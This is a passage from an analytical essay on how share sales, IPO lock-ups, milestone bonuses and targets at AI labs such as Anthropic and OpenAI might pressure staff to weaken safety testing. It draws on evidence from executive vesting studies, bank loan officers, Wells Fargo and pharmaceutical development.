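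The first two days of trading showed how much the date of a sale can matter. The shares opened at $111.50, and analysts' average target was about $116, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). They closed the second day at $88.30. An employee with 100,000 vested shares who sold 10,000 at the opening price would have received $1.1 million, and her other 90,000 would have lost $2.1 million in value by the end of the next day. MarketWatch notes that outsiders cannot yet tell how many staff sold.

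Employees at Cerebras, an AI chip maker that had listed six months earlier, had a similar experience. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* recounts how the company's shares fell sharply and staff who had kept theirs lost out. Staff who have seen this happen may closely watch the share price as each release date approaches.

A stock market listing also brings insider trading law into an evaluator's work. If she discovers a dangerous flaw on December 10 and the news would move the share price, she may not sell shares on December 15 unless the company has published it. She then has a financial reason to want quick disclosure, which is good for safety, or to decide that the flaw is too minor to matter to investors, which is bad for safety.

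Many listed companies let staff trade only in the weeks after quarterly results. Anthropic considered a stricter system that would require every employee to sell shares through a plan with dates, amounts and prices fixed in advance, according to a Chinese report from July 2026 (董, *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*). Only 13% of the large American companies in the S&P 100 index require or encourage even directors and executives to trade exclusively this way. Anthropic wanted to keep sharing information freely inside the company without exposing staff to accusations of insider trading. It had not made a final decision at the time of the report.

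Plans that schedule share sales in advance would stop an evaluator from rushing to sell when she finds a problem. But she would still know when her next sale was due and would still gain from a high price on that day.

### The opposite effects of a coming sale and a completed one

The earlier calculation of whether an equity holder gains from a release assumed that she keeps her shares. Now suppose she will soon sell a fraction s of them, and any accident would happen after the sale. Delay lowers the value of her whole stake, W, by the fraction d. An accident, which release makes more likely by p, reduces only the part she still owns by the fraction L. Her gain from release becomes:

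W(d − pL(1 − s))

She is better off with release if p is below d/(L(1 − s)). The table uses the same invented values as before, a 3% loss from delay (d) and a 50% loss from an accident (L).

| Share of stake she is about to sell | Highest accident risk at which release pays her more |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 60% |

Anthropic's 10% limit on first-day sales therefore barely changes the highest accident risk at which an employee can still expect to profit from a release, while selling half a stake doubles it. A lock-up lowers it, because an employee who cannot sell for six months bears the full loss in share value from any accident in that time.

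The calculation applies only if a delay would lower the price she receives. In the weeks before the company and the buyers agree on the price of a tender offer, a successful launch could raise it for every seller. Once the price is fixed, delaying a launch by a few weeks may not affect the sale, and the pressure is mainly to avoid news serious enough to make the buyers withdraw.

The engineer in the previous section had $1 million in savings and $4 million of unvested equity, and for her a 20% chance of losing the equity was as bad as a certain loss of about $1.4 million. Suppose she also has vested shares, which she counts as worthless until she can sell them, and she sells them in a tender offer for $6 million after tax. She then has less at stake in the company and more money in the bank, and the same 20% risk is only as bad as a certain loss of about $950,000.

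The sale makes it easier for her to object, but however much she sells, objecting will still cost her at least $800,000 on average, because a tender offer does not let her sell unvested equity.

When a company lets staff sell shares often, they may never have a clear period without another sale to wait for. OpenAI's eight sales in five years average one every seven or eight months, so an employee who has just sold can usually expect another chance within a year. Wilson describes such sales as a way of keeping staff who might otherwise grow frustrated with wealth they cannot use. Employees have a further reason to stay if the next sale again favors current staff.

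Some evidence from other industries suggests that going public makes it harder for a company to keep its researchers. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared American companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. To avoid comparing strong companies with weak ones, he used stock market swings just after each filing, which influenced whether a company went ahead but had little to do with its research. Companies that listed lost more of their skilled inventors, and the inventors who stayed produced less valuable patents.

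Bernstein did not study why people left, and an inventor who leaves to found a start-up is not protesting. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published the day Anthropic's shares began trading, also raised the possibility that employees would leave. By early December it was too soon to tell whether they would, because the shares had traded for little more than two weeks and most were still under the lock-up. Departures could also make a lab less careful if the employees who worry most about safety are the first to use their money to leave.

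### The November 2023 letter at OpenAI

OpenAI was in the final stages of a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion when the board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information, a technology news site, that they expected the sale to fall through or the price to drop. Over the next few days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. He returned late on Tuesday, and The Information reported that the sale was on again.

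The sequence fits the theory that staff acted to save their payout. A $1 billion sale was large for a company of that size. It averaged more than $1 million per employee, although former employees and investors could also have taken part.

Showing that the share sale influenced employees' decision to sign, though, would require comparing those who had shares to sell with those who did not. If money was the main reason, employees with shares should have signed sooner and at a higher rate. But more than 90% of all staff signed, which leaves little room for a difference in rates, and nobody has published the order of signatures alongside what each person owned.

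Many signers probably had no equity they could sell. OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023, so close to half of the signers had joined that year. If the 2023 sale had a two-year rule like the one in 2024, most of these new employees could not have taken part. They still had unvested equity that would have lost value if the company collapsed, so their signatures are better evidence against the pending sale as the main motive than against equity in general.

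Signing also carried little financial risk. An employee who threatens to resign loses her unvested equity only if she actually leaves, and according to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. Once most of her colleagues had signed, even an employee who privately agreed with the board had good reason to add her name.

It is also unclear whether the staff were making a choice about safety. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it but did not point to a dangerous model or a launch it wanted to stop, so employees could support him without believing they were putting money ahead of caution. Whatever the employees' motives, future directors have seen how quickly a united staff can reverse a board's decision, and they may hesitate before making one that also threatens a share sale.

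### How executives behave when their shares vest

Better evidence on sale dates comes from chief executives of listed American companies, who often sell shares soon after they vest. The vesting dates follow from grants that boards made years earlier, so executives don't choose them in response to how business is going. Researchers can therefore use these dates to identify periods when an executive has a strong interest in the current share price.

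In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) found that companies' spending on research and on buildings and equipment grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's equity was due to vest. In those quarters, the companies also gave investors more optimistic profit guidance, and analysts raised their forecasts. Cutting research spending raises reported profit immediately, but the harm to the company appears years later.

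*The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, a follow-up by Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022), linked vesting equity to more share buybacks and acquisitions. It also found that larger amounts of vesting equity went with worse shareholder returns in the years after those deals. These findings make it less likely that executives under pressure are generally cutting projects that deserved to go, which would not hurt shareholders.

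Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto, Groen-Xu and Wang (2018), in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, found that chief executives released 20% more discretionary news, meaning news whose timing the company controls, in months when they had equity vesting. The increase came entirely from good news. Announcements fell in the month before and the month after, which suggests that executives moved news into the vesting month. The share price rose temporarily, and the executives sold soon afterward.

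Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, used an accounting rule that made companies report the cost of options. Hundreds of companies let their executives' options vest early to avoid the expense. The rule took effect at different times depending on when each company's financial year ended, so the timing was close to random. After their options vested early, chief executives cut investment, reported higher short-term profits and later sold more of their equity. Because an accounting deadline caused the early vesting, this is stronger evidence that the chance to sell changed their behavior.

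Safety testing is like research spending in that a lab pays for it now and benefits later, if at all, and outsiders cannot easily tell when a lab does less of it. A chief executive who expected to sell shares soon could therefore face the same temptation to cut safety testing. The studies are less informative about an evaluator, who does not set the budget and whose own share sale is too small to justify moving a launch.

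The studies also do not show that executives hide danger. The study of news releases found more good news in vesting months but no change in bad news. This gives little support to the fear that an evaluator would hold back an alarming report until she had sold her shares. However, the law requires chief executives of listed companies to disclose certain bad news, while labs never have to publish many of their test results.

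Researchers could look for the same pattern in AI by comparing the dates of share sales with those of model launches and safety reports. They would need many sales, because labs release models so often that some launch will fall near almost any date. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, just after the first reports that it was in talks to let staff sell shares at a $500 billion valuation. The company may have wanted a strong launch before agreeing on a price, or the model may have been ready.

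## Bonuses that pay out when a target is reached

An upcoming share sale gives an employee a reason to care about the company's value at the time of the sale. A milestone bonus can affect her choices more directly, because it can depend on a date or result that her own work helps determine.

There is no public evidence that a frontier lab has paid researchers a bonus for releasing a model. Such bonuses may still exist, because labs rarely publish employment contracts and listed companies have to disclose individual pay only for directors and top executives. The publicly known awards went mostly to executives, and most of the targets concern the company's value or its stock market listing.

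### Known awards at AI companies

| Company | Recipients | What has to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Four senior executives | The share price passes levels between $1,116 and $3,727 within five years |
| Meta | New AI staff | Performance conditions that Meta has not published |
| Anthropic | Dario and Daniela Amodei | The company lists its shares, and they stay |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | SpaceX reaches set market values and builds data centers in space |
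| SpaceX | Elon Musk | SpaceX reaches set market values and establishes a colony on Mars |

Meta's chief technology, product, operating and financial officers each received 653,865 options in 2026, according to Chen and Yu in *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance*. If Meta's share price reached the highest exercise price, each executive's options would be worth about $626 million, but that would take a roughly sixfold rise in the company's market value. These figures imply a share price of around $620 at the time of the article, so even the options with the lowest exercise price pay nothing unless the share price rises by about 80%.

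Someone who held only these options would have nothing to lose from a gamble, like the holder of the $50 option in the earlier example. But the executives do have something to lose, because they also received RSUs. At $620 a share, three of them received RSUs worth about $49 million each. Chen and Yu contrast the plan with Tesla's awards to Musk, which set operational milestones as well as market-value targets and allowed ten years to reach them. Meta's options depend only on market value, so they give the executives a reason to rush a model only if the executives expect its release to raise the share price.

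Less is known about Meta's researchers. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Bloomberg report that stock grants to new AI staff typically depend on performance and may take more than four years to vest. This is hard to reconcile with Lutz's statement that grants to star recruits often vest immediately, though terms may vary by person. Meta's spokesperson said that others had "misrepresented" its pay packages. Nobody has published how Meta measures performance, which matters because a grant tied to a manager's yearly rating would put much less pressure on a safety test than one tied to a launch date.

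At Anthropic, the listing itself was a target. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company granted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, about 2.9 million RSUs each in 2026. The units pay out in quarterly installments over several years, but only after the listing and only while the two remain at the company. *Exclusive-Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, also describes one condition about staying and another about the listing.

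At the offer price of $83, each sibling's units are worth about $244 million. Until November 2026, the units gave both siblings a reason to avoid anything that might stop the listing, such as a safety scandal or a long delay to an important model. Their existing shares already gave them a far larger reason. Gerut puts each co-founder's stake at 231 million to 244 million shares, or about $20 billion at the same price, so the new units added little more than 1%. All seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their stock to charity, though the pledges are not legally binding.

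Neither account of Anthropic's filing mentions a bonus for releasing a model. The pay tables cover the Amodeis but not the other five co-founders or the researchers, who could still receive such a bonus.

Investors have also set targets for Anthropic as a company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contracts that allow Google to make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. The revenue targets are blacked out in the published copies. Staff would not receive this money, but managers who know how much a missed target could cost the company may push their teams to meet it even without bonuses.

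Musk's two awards are the only ones in the table known to require a technical result. The smaller one replaced an award from xAI and consists of 302.1 million shares in 12 equal parts, according to The Edge Singapore. The market value goals run from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion. If they are evenly spaced, SpaceX's $1.77 trillion value at listing was already above the first two. But Musk receives nothing until SpaceX has data centers off Earth that can deliver "100 terawatts of compute per year."

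The larger award requires SpaceX to reach a market value of up to $7.5 trillion and put a million people on Mars, KSL reports. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026) puts the combined value of both awards at $760 billion if SpaceX reaches the highest goals. The Edge Singapore reports that SpaceX has not yet recorded any expense for them. American accounting rules generally require a company to start recording the expense once it considers a performance target probable, which suggests that SpaceX does not yet expect to meet the targets for either award. Targets this distant give Musk little reason to rush any particular model, though one of them rewards him for expanding computing power very quickly.

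### A bonus that depends on one date

Suppose a lab promises an engineer $500,000 if her team releases a model by June 30. The team is certain to meet the deadline if it releases the model as it is. The engineer wants to run one more safety test, which has a 30% chance of making the team miss the deadline. On average, the test would cost her 30% of $500,000, or $150,000.

More generally, if B is the bonus, the test costs her:

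B × (chance of making the date without the test − chance with it)

Her equity would give her a much weaker reason to skip the test. In the earlier example, a months-long delay lowered the company's value by 3%. If the engineer has a $2 million stake, she would lose $60,000, so a 30% chance of that delay costs her $18,000 on average. A later accident would also reduce her equity, but she would keep the bonus unless the lab could take it back.

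An engineer who starts a two-week test may delay the release by herself. This incentive therefore isn't weakened, as it is with equity, by a low chance that one person's decision will change the outcome. If 40 people on the team are due the same bonus, her test would cost the group $6 million on average, and her colleagues would know she had asked for it.

The pressure also depends on how close the team is to missing the date. This table uses invented probabilities to show the cost of the same test at different points.

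| Position of the team | Chance of making the date without the test | Chance with the test | Average cost to the engineer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well ahead of schedule | 100% | 99% | $5,000 |
| Just on schedule | 100% | 70% | $150,000 |
| Slightly behind | 40% | 10% | $150,000 |
| Certain to miss the date | 0% | 0% | $0 |

The test costs her thirty times as much when the team is barely on schedule as when it has plenty of time. This is a problem for safety because evaluators can test a finished model only near the end of a project, when there is usually little time left.

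Shortcuts also become most valuable near the deadline. If a team has a 40% chance of making the date and could raise it to 90% by dropping a planned check, dropping it is worth $250,000 to each member. A team that is far ahead or has no hope of making the date would gain little or nothing. A lab that looked only at average behavior over the year might therefore miss most of the harm.

A bonus that shrank by $5,000 for each extra day would spread the pressure more evenly. A test that delayed the release by two weeks would cost the engineer $70,000, no matter how close the team was to its original date. Staff would still have a reason to hurry, but they would no longer lose the whole $500,000 by missing the date by one day.

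The lab could also require the team to complete the test before anyone receives the bonus. The engineer would no longer gain by skipping the test, but she would still gain by choosing a quick version or one the model was likely to pass.

### Work that is hard to measure

A bonus can reduce safety work even without a deadline, by drawing people's time toward something else. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled an employee who divides her effort among several tasks, some of which her employer cannot measure well. If the tasks compete for her time, a reward for one makes her neglect the others. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for work that competes with it. Sometimes the employer should pay a fixed salary, even if it can measure one of the tasks accurately. One of their examples is a teacher who receives a bonus for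 pupils' test scores and so spends less time encouraging creative thinking.

Suppose a researcher splits a 40-hour week between raising a model's scores on capability tests and looking for dangerous behavior. She values the professional satisfaction from the first hour of either at $200, and from each additional hour of the same work at $5 less. On a fixed salary she spends 20 hours on each, because another hour of either would then be worth the same $100 to her.

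Now the lab introduces a bonus for higher capability scores that works out at b dollars for each hour she spends on them. She shifts her time until another hour of either task is worth the same to her. If x is the number of hours she spends on capability scores:

200 + b − 5x = 200 − 5(40 − x)

x = 20 + b/10

Every extra $10 an hour therefore moves one hour a week away from safety testing.

| Bonus per hour of capability work | Hours on capability scores | Hours on safety testing | Weekly bonus |
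| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $0 |
| $50 | 25 | 15 | $1,250 |
| $100 | 30 | 10 | $3,000 |
| $200 | 40 | 0 | $8,000 |

At the highest rate, she does no safety testing, although she cares about it as much as before. That bonus comes to about $400,000 a year, well below the average stock pay at OpenAI. Her managers would see the scores rise, but they would have no comparable measure of what the lab had lost.

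The result depends on the two tasks competing. If looking for dangerous behavior also uncovered faults that lowered the model's scores, a bonus for scores could lead her to do more of it. She might also work longer hours instead of giving up safety testing. Both outcomes seem more likely for ordinary bugs than for rare dangers that don't affect the scores.

Labs can measure capability far more easily than safety. A capability test produces a score within hours or days. When a safety test finds no problems, the model may be safe or the test may be poor, and the lab may not learn which until long after release. Paying for the number of safety tests would not solve this, because staff could run many easy ones.

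A company can direct people's effort with a measure of success even if no bonus depends on it. In December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's most important metric, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Under this metric, money earned soon counts for more than the same amount earned later. Brockman asked staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and advised against chasing measures such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue."

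Constantin mentions no bonus linked to this metric, and OpenAI may judge its safety teams differently. But safety testing usually contributes to revenue even less directly than extra users do, mostly by preventing accidents that would drive customers away. Promotions and computing power could draw researchers away from safety work, as a cash bonus could, if they go to the projects that do best on the main metric.

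Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that an employer can strongly reward the first without damaging the second. A lab with a separate safety team partly achieves this, but it would lose much of the benefit if it paid evaluators the same launch bonus as the engineers whose models they test.

### Quotas and commissions

Some of the closest evidence on ordinary staff comes from bank loan officers. Like risk evaluators, they decide whether something is safe enough to approve, and they often know more about the case than their managers.

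*Nonlinear Incentives and Mortgage Officers' Decisions* (Tzioumis and Gee, 2013) examines officers at an American lender who had to meet a minimum monthly quota. The officers approved more mortgages toward the end of the month, and borrowers were more likely to fall behind on the loans made then. Part of the increase may have come from borrowers' own timing, because they can reduce their upfront interest by completing a purchase at the end of a month. But that saving alone would not explain why borrowers fell behind more often on those loans.

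Staff can also respond to a threshold by changing when they finish their work. Larkin's *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014) examines business software salespeople whose commission rate rose with their total sales for the quarter. They timed deals to fall in the quarters when they would earn the most commission and offered customers larger discounts to close on time. Larkin estimates that this cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue. The salespeople could do this without breaking any rules because the company let them negotiate prices. An evaluator who can decide how much testing is enough could also favor an earlier date without breaking a rule.

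*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) provides evidence that pay can lower the quality of judgments. The evidence is stronger because the bank it studied changed how it paid some of its small-business loan officers and not others, so the two groups can be compared. Officers who began to receive pay based on the volume of their lending made 31% more loans, their average loan was 15% larger, and their loans were 28% more likely to default.

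The extra loans looked no riskier in the bank's files than earlier loans had. The officers seem to have relied more on the figures in each file and less on what they had learned about the borrower in other ways. Holmström and Milgrom's argument predicts this kind of decline, since the bank could count loans but could not measure an officer's unrecorded doubts. A lab that reviewed only the written results of its safety tests could miss a similar decline.

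Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) tested several pay schemes in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* by asking experienced loan officers in India to assess real past applications. The researchers knew whether each borrower had repaid. Officers who received large rewards for good loans and penalties for bad ones examined the applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions than officers with weaker incentives. Bonuses for approving as many loans as possible led to worse lending.

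An earlier version of the study also reported that officers rated the same loans as less risky when the pay scheme encouraged approval, so the bonus seems to have changed their view of the risk as well as their decisions. If evaluators responded the same way, a launch bonus could distort a lab's risk reports even if everyone who wrote them was honest.

A lab would find it harder to reproduce the success of pay based on repayment. Loans default often enough for a bank to identify a careless officer after a few hundred decisions. If a reckless release has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, about 99 out of 100 people who approve one will appear to have judged correctly.

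Targets can also encourage people to misreport their results. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma asked students to make words from a set of letters and report their own scores. Students given a specific goal overstated their scores more often than students told only to do their best, and those who just missed the goal were especially likely to overstate them. This happened even when reaching the goal earned no money, so a lab could not prevent it just by removing the bonus and keeping the target. However, the students had little at stake and knew a false score would not hurt anyone.

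### Wells Fargo's sales targets

In September 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties because its staff had opened accounts that customers had not requested. The bank had set demanding sales targets for its branches and their employees. It had dismissed some 5,300 people for related misconduct over about five years. In 2017 a wider review found up to 3.5 million accounts that customers might not have authorized.

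The bonuses were fairly small. *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* (Tayan, 2016) puts them at up to 3% of pay for tellers and 15% to 20% for the bankers who sold accounts. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), from the bank's independent directors, describes managers pressing staff to meet targets that many considered unrealistic, and employees who feared losing their jobs if they failed. The threat of dismissal may therefore have mattered more than the bonus.

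This makes Wells Fargo relevant to labs that pay no milestone bonuses. If an engineer has $4 million of unvested equity and thinks that missing a launch date would raise her chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points, her expected loss from missing it is $200,000. That is less than the $500,000 bonus in the earlier example, but she faces this loss even if her contract includes no bonus.

The Wells Fargo case cannot show how much of the misconduct the targets caused, because no comparable group of branches operated without them. The bank dismissed roughly 1% of its branch workforce a year, so most employees either did not cheat or were not caught. But the misconduct continued for years while the bank dismissed people and kept the targets in place. The bank stopped setting product sales goals for branch staff in October 2016.

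### Pay that tolerates early failure

Short-term targets can also discourage staff from trying better methods, because a new approach often fails at first. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) analyzes how to pay someone who must choose between a familiar method and an untested one. It finds that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, but pays well for later success.

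Suppose a researcher has ten months to look for dangerous behavior in a series of models. A familiar method finds dangerous behavior in half of the months she uses it. A new method has a 30% chance of working in the first month. If it does, she can expect it to work in 70% of later months. Otherwise, she will return to the familiar method.

If she tries the new method, her chance of success in each later month is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 56%. Over the ten months she can expect 0.3 + 9 × 0.56, or 5.34, successes, compared with 5 from the familiar method. The lab should want her to try it, but whether she gains depends on how the lab pays her.

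| When the lab pays her for successes | Paid successes with the familiar method | Paid successes if she tries the new one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First month only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| All ten months | 5.0 | 5.34 |
| Last nine months only | 4.5 | 5.04 |
| All ten months, with dismissal if the first month fails | 2.75 | 2.19 |

A bonus for first-month results makes the familiar method better for her. If the lab ignores first-month results, the new method becomes more attractive because an early failure doesn't reduce her pay. In the last row, the threat of dismissal makes her choose the familiar method even though the lab pays her for every success.

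Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds and could either follow a previous manager's strategy or try other locations, recipes and prices. The previous manager had not used the most profitable location. Some participants received a fixed wage, some a share of their profits from every round, and some a share of their profits from only the last ten rounds.

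By the final round, about 80% of participants paid only for later profits had chosen the best location, compared with about 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid for profits throughout. In a further test, the threat of being stopped early for poor results made participants explore less. Compensating those who were stopped reduced this effect.

Equity that vests over several years partly resembles the successful contract, since a researcher can have a poor first year and still benefit if the company does well later. But she forfeits the unvested part if the company dismisses her for that poor year, so the equity will encourage her to try uncertain methods only if she feels secure in her job. OpenAI reduced this problem slightly for new staff by removing its vesting cliff.

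Short planning periods may have the opposite effect. Constantin reports that Brockman's memo also set a planning horizon of about six months. Brockman considered a two-year horizon too long for a field that changes as quickly as AI. He made exceptions for some long-term projects, such as drug development. A new way of detecting dangerous behavior could easily take more than six months to validate, though that period may be sensible for a product in a fast-moving market.

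Manso's argument applies better to safety research than to release decisions, because a failed testing method rarely hurts anyone outside the company. A lab could therefore forgive such failures without encouraging anyone to risk releasing a dangerous model.

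## Targets and deadlines in drug development, driverless cars and aircraft

Developing drugs, driverless cars and aircraft is more like the work of researchers at AI labs than lending or sales is. Developers in these industries spend years on one project, can't know whether it will succeed, and find many of its dangers by testing it, while loan officers and salespeople finish a piece of work in days or weeks. Some of the developers' failures have detailed public records, although few of those records cover pay.

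### How weak drug candidates survive

A drug company first tests a candidate in the laboratory and in animals. In Phase I trials it gives the drug to a small number of people, mainly to check its safety and find a tolerable dose. Phase II trials look for the first evidence that the drug works in patients, and Phase III trials test it on hundreds or thousands of them. After each phase the company decides whether to pay for the next, and after Phase III it can ask a regulator for approval. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* (Unwin, Challis and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of approval at 13.8% for a drug entering Phase I and 59.0% for one entering Phase III.

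Because most candidates fail, a company gains a lot by recognizing failures early. Suppose a company can test only one candidate at a time and each has a 10% chance of success. On average it will go through nine failures before its first success. If each failure takes three years to recognize and a success takes five years to develop, the average wait is 9 × 3 + 5, or 32 years. The table uses invented figures to show how the wait changes under other policies.

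| Policy | Years spent on each failure | Years spent on the success | Average wait for the first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current practice | 3 | 5 | 32 years |
| Recognize failures sooner | 1 | 5 | 14 years |
| Develop successes faster | 3 | 3 | 30 years |
| Develop successes faster by postponing tests that expose failures | 4 | 3 | 39 years |

In the last row, the company hurries but ends up waiting longer. McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues (2020) call this the development speed paradox in *Schrödinger's pipeline and the outsourcing of pharmaceutical innovation*. They write that research productivity fell in the 1990s even though companies halved their development times.

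The people running a project may still gain by continuing it. Suppose a project leader receives $50,000 whenever one of her candidates enters Phase II. Her current candidate has a 2% chance of approval, an approved drug would be worth $1 billion, and the remaining trials would cost $60 million on average. Moving the candidate into Phase II would lose the company $40 million on average but earn the leader $50,000.

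Paying her only for approved drugs would weaken this incentive but not reverse it. With a bonus of $500,000 for approval, continuing would still be worth $10,000 to her on average, because she pays none of the cost of the trials. Her team might also lose their jobs if she stopped the project, and she could rarely prove she had been right to stop, since nobody learns what an abandoned drug would have done.

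*Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) examines the barriers to stopping early and discusses "quick-kill" strategies, in which companies bring forward the decision to end a project. McMeekin and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, call the reluctance to stop "progression bias" and consider large drug companies notoriously prone to it. They make an argument about the industry but present no data on how pay affects these decisions.

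Unwin and colleagues write that companies still reward project leaders for moving compounds forward quickly, which encourages them to skip small studies of how a drug acts in the body. One of their examples is bardoxolone methyl, a kidney drug that did well in Phase II and advanced rapidly to a Phase III trial with more than 2,000 patients. The trial ended early because of excess cardiovascular events. Unwin and colleagues think that detailed studies of blood flow might have predicted the danger, but they do not show that bonuses sped up the drug's development.

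### Companies that depend on one drug

*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. It compared established companies with smaller ones that had not yet successfully developed a drug. The smaller companies were more likely to move a candidate from Phase I to Phase II. Their Phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of their Phase II candidates went on to Phase III or won approval.

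The smaller companies' candidates did worse in Phase II, which suggests that these companies were not simply better at finding good drugs. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with only one viable drug were reluctant to give it up, even when shareholders would have been better off. The pattern was stronger at small companies with large cash reserves, which could afford to continue. But the comparison does not separate the effect of pay from other motives. A manager whose company has no other product may keep developing a drug to protect her job, her reputation or her colleagues' jobs, regardless of any bonuses in her contract.

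*Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) comes closer to testing the effect of pay. It covers more than 10,000 clinical trial projects that American companies began between 1985 and 2019. The average trial phase finished nearly a year late. For each standard deviation of extra delay, the chance that a company dropped the drug fell by 4 percentage points, from an average of 31%.

A company might have learned something good about the drug during a delay, so Guenzel and Liu also looked at delays caused by trial sites being crowded with other studies. These delays had a similar effect. They also checked whether companies continued only because they had no other drugs to develop, and found that this did not explain the result.

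The effect was much stronger where the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. Guenzel and Liu suggest that these executives feared investors would see a canceled project as bad news about the company or its leader. The effect was also twice as strong when the same chief executive was in charge throughout the delayed phase, so pride or a sense of responsibility probably mattered too. Companies did not assign pay at random, so executives with large stakes may have differed in other ways.

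Drugs that narrowly reached the market because companies persisted with them had somewhat more reports of harm, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Persistence brought more treatments to market for diseases that had few or none, although companies started fewer new projects.

Like the small drug companies, OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on one kind of product, so their leaders may find it harder to abandon a disappointing model than Alphabet's leaders would. The analogy is loose because a lab that holds back one model can usually keep selling the previous one.

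### AstraZeneca's change of targets

The clearest case of pay affecting technical judgment comes from the drug company AstraZeneca. Mene Pangalos, who joined as a research head in 2010, said the company had given scientists incentives to reach targets for the number of molecules in development, according to pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head*. About half of those molecules were back-ups in case a leading candidate failed.

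AstraZeneca reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010 and published the results in 2014. Krol (2014), in *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection*, recounts that the company judged teams by how many compounds they had in active testing. Many back-up compounds were only slight variations on the leading drug, and teams had no reason to expect them to do better. One project had seven back-ups, and all of them failed because of the same toxic effect. Compared with the industry, an unusually large number of AstraZeneca's drugs passed Phase I, and a disproportionate number then failed in Phase II.

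The targets seem to have made teams more willing to advance drugs without good evidence. Of the teams whose projects closed because the drug didn't work, 40% said they had lacked either clear data linking the drug's biological target to the disease or a reliable animal model of the disease. These teams were looking back at failures, so some may have remembered more doubt than they felt at the time.

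Safety warnings did not always stop a project either. Pangalos told BiotechDispatch's *'Growing' the company rather than 'protecting' it* that the company had responded to signs of danger by lowering the dose in trials, usually until the drug no longer worked. He blamed this on rewarding scientists simply for putting molecules into trials. The lower doses may well have protected volunteers, but they also meant the company kept testing drugs that had little chance of helping anyone. Similarly, a team at an AI lab could add a filter that gets a model past a safety test without fixing the underlying fault.

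In 2011 AstraZeneca introduced its "5R" framework for judging whether a project has the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. Teams had to explain why they expected a drug to affect a disease, and the company moved from rewarding quantity to rewarding quality. BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018) reports that 19% of AstraZeneca's drug candidates completed Phase III in 2012–2016, up from 4% in 2005–2010. Over the same period the industry average fell from 6% to 4%, according to an Endpoints News article on Pangalos's departure from the company.

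A higher success rate does not necessarily mean more successful drugs. If a company has 100 candidates and four succeed, its success rate is 4%. If it drops 79 that would have failed anyway, four of the remaining 21 succeed, and the rate rises to 19%. The company saves a lot of money and spares people pointless trials, but it still produces the same four drugs. Krol reports that AstraZeneca's early portfolio became significantly smaller.

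The company also made many other changes at the same time. It appointed a new chief executive in 2012, cut its research operations to concentrate on fewer areas, and began moving its British research base to Cambridge. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the new results covered well-understood biological targets and conventional drug types, so they didn't test the framework on the most novel science.

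Some of the improvement may have happened without any reform. Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020), in *The endless frontier?*, examined more than 50,000 drug projects across the industry and found lower failure rates in trials begun in 2010–2013 than in those begun in the previous decade, although the fall in Phase III could have been due to chance. This seems to conflict with the falling industry average that Endpoints News gives, but the two sources may cover different companies and years.

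AstraZeneca's staff produced the review and the success rates, and they had an interest in showing that the company had recovered. Krol notes that the review appeared while AstraZeneca was fighting a takeover bid from Pfizer. Still, the near-identical back-ups are hard to explain without the volume targets, because each back-up added little scientifically but counted toward a team's total.

### Deadlines without bonuses

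Deadlines can affect even people who gain no money from an approval, such as government drug reviewers. Under a 1992 American law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency aims to finish most reviews by set dates. Its staff generally may not own shares in the companies whose drugs they review.

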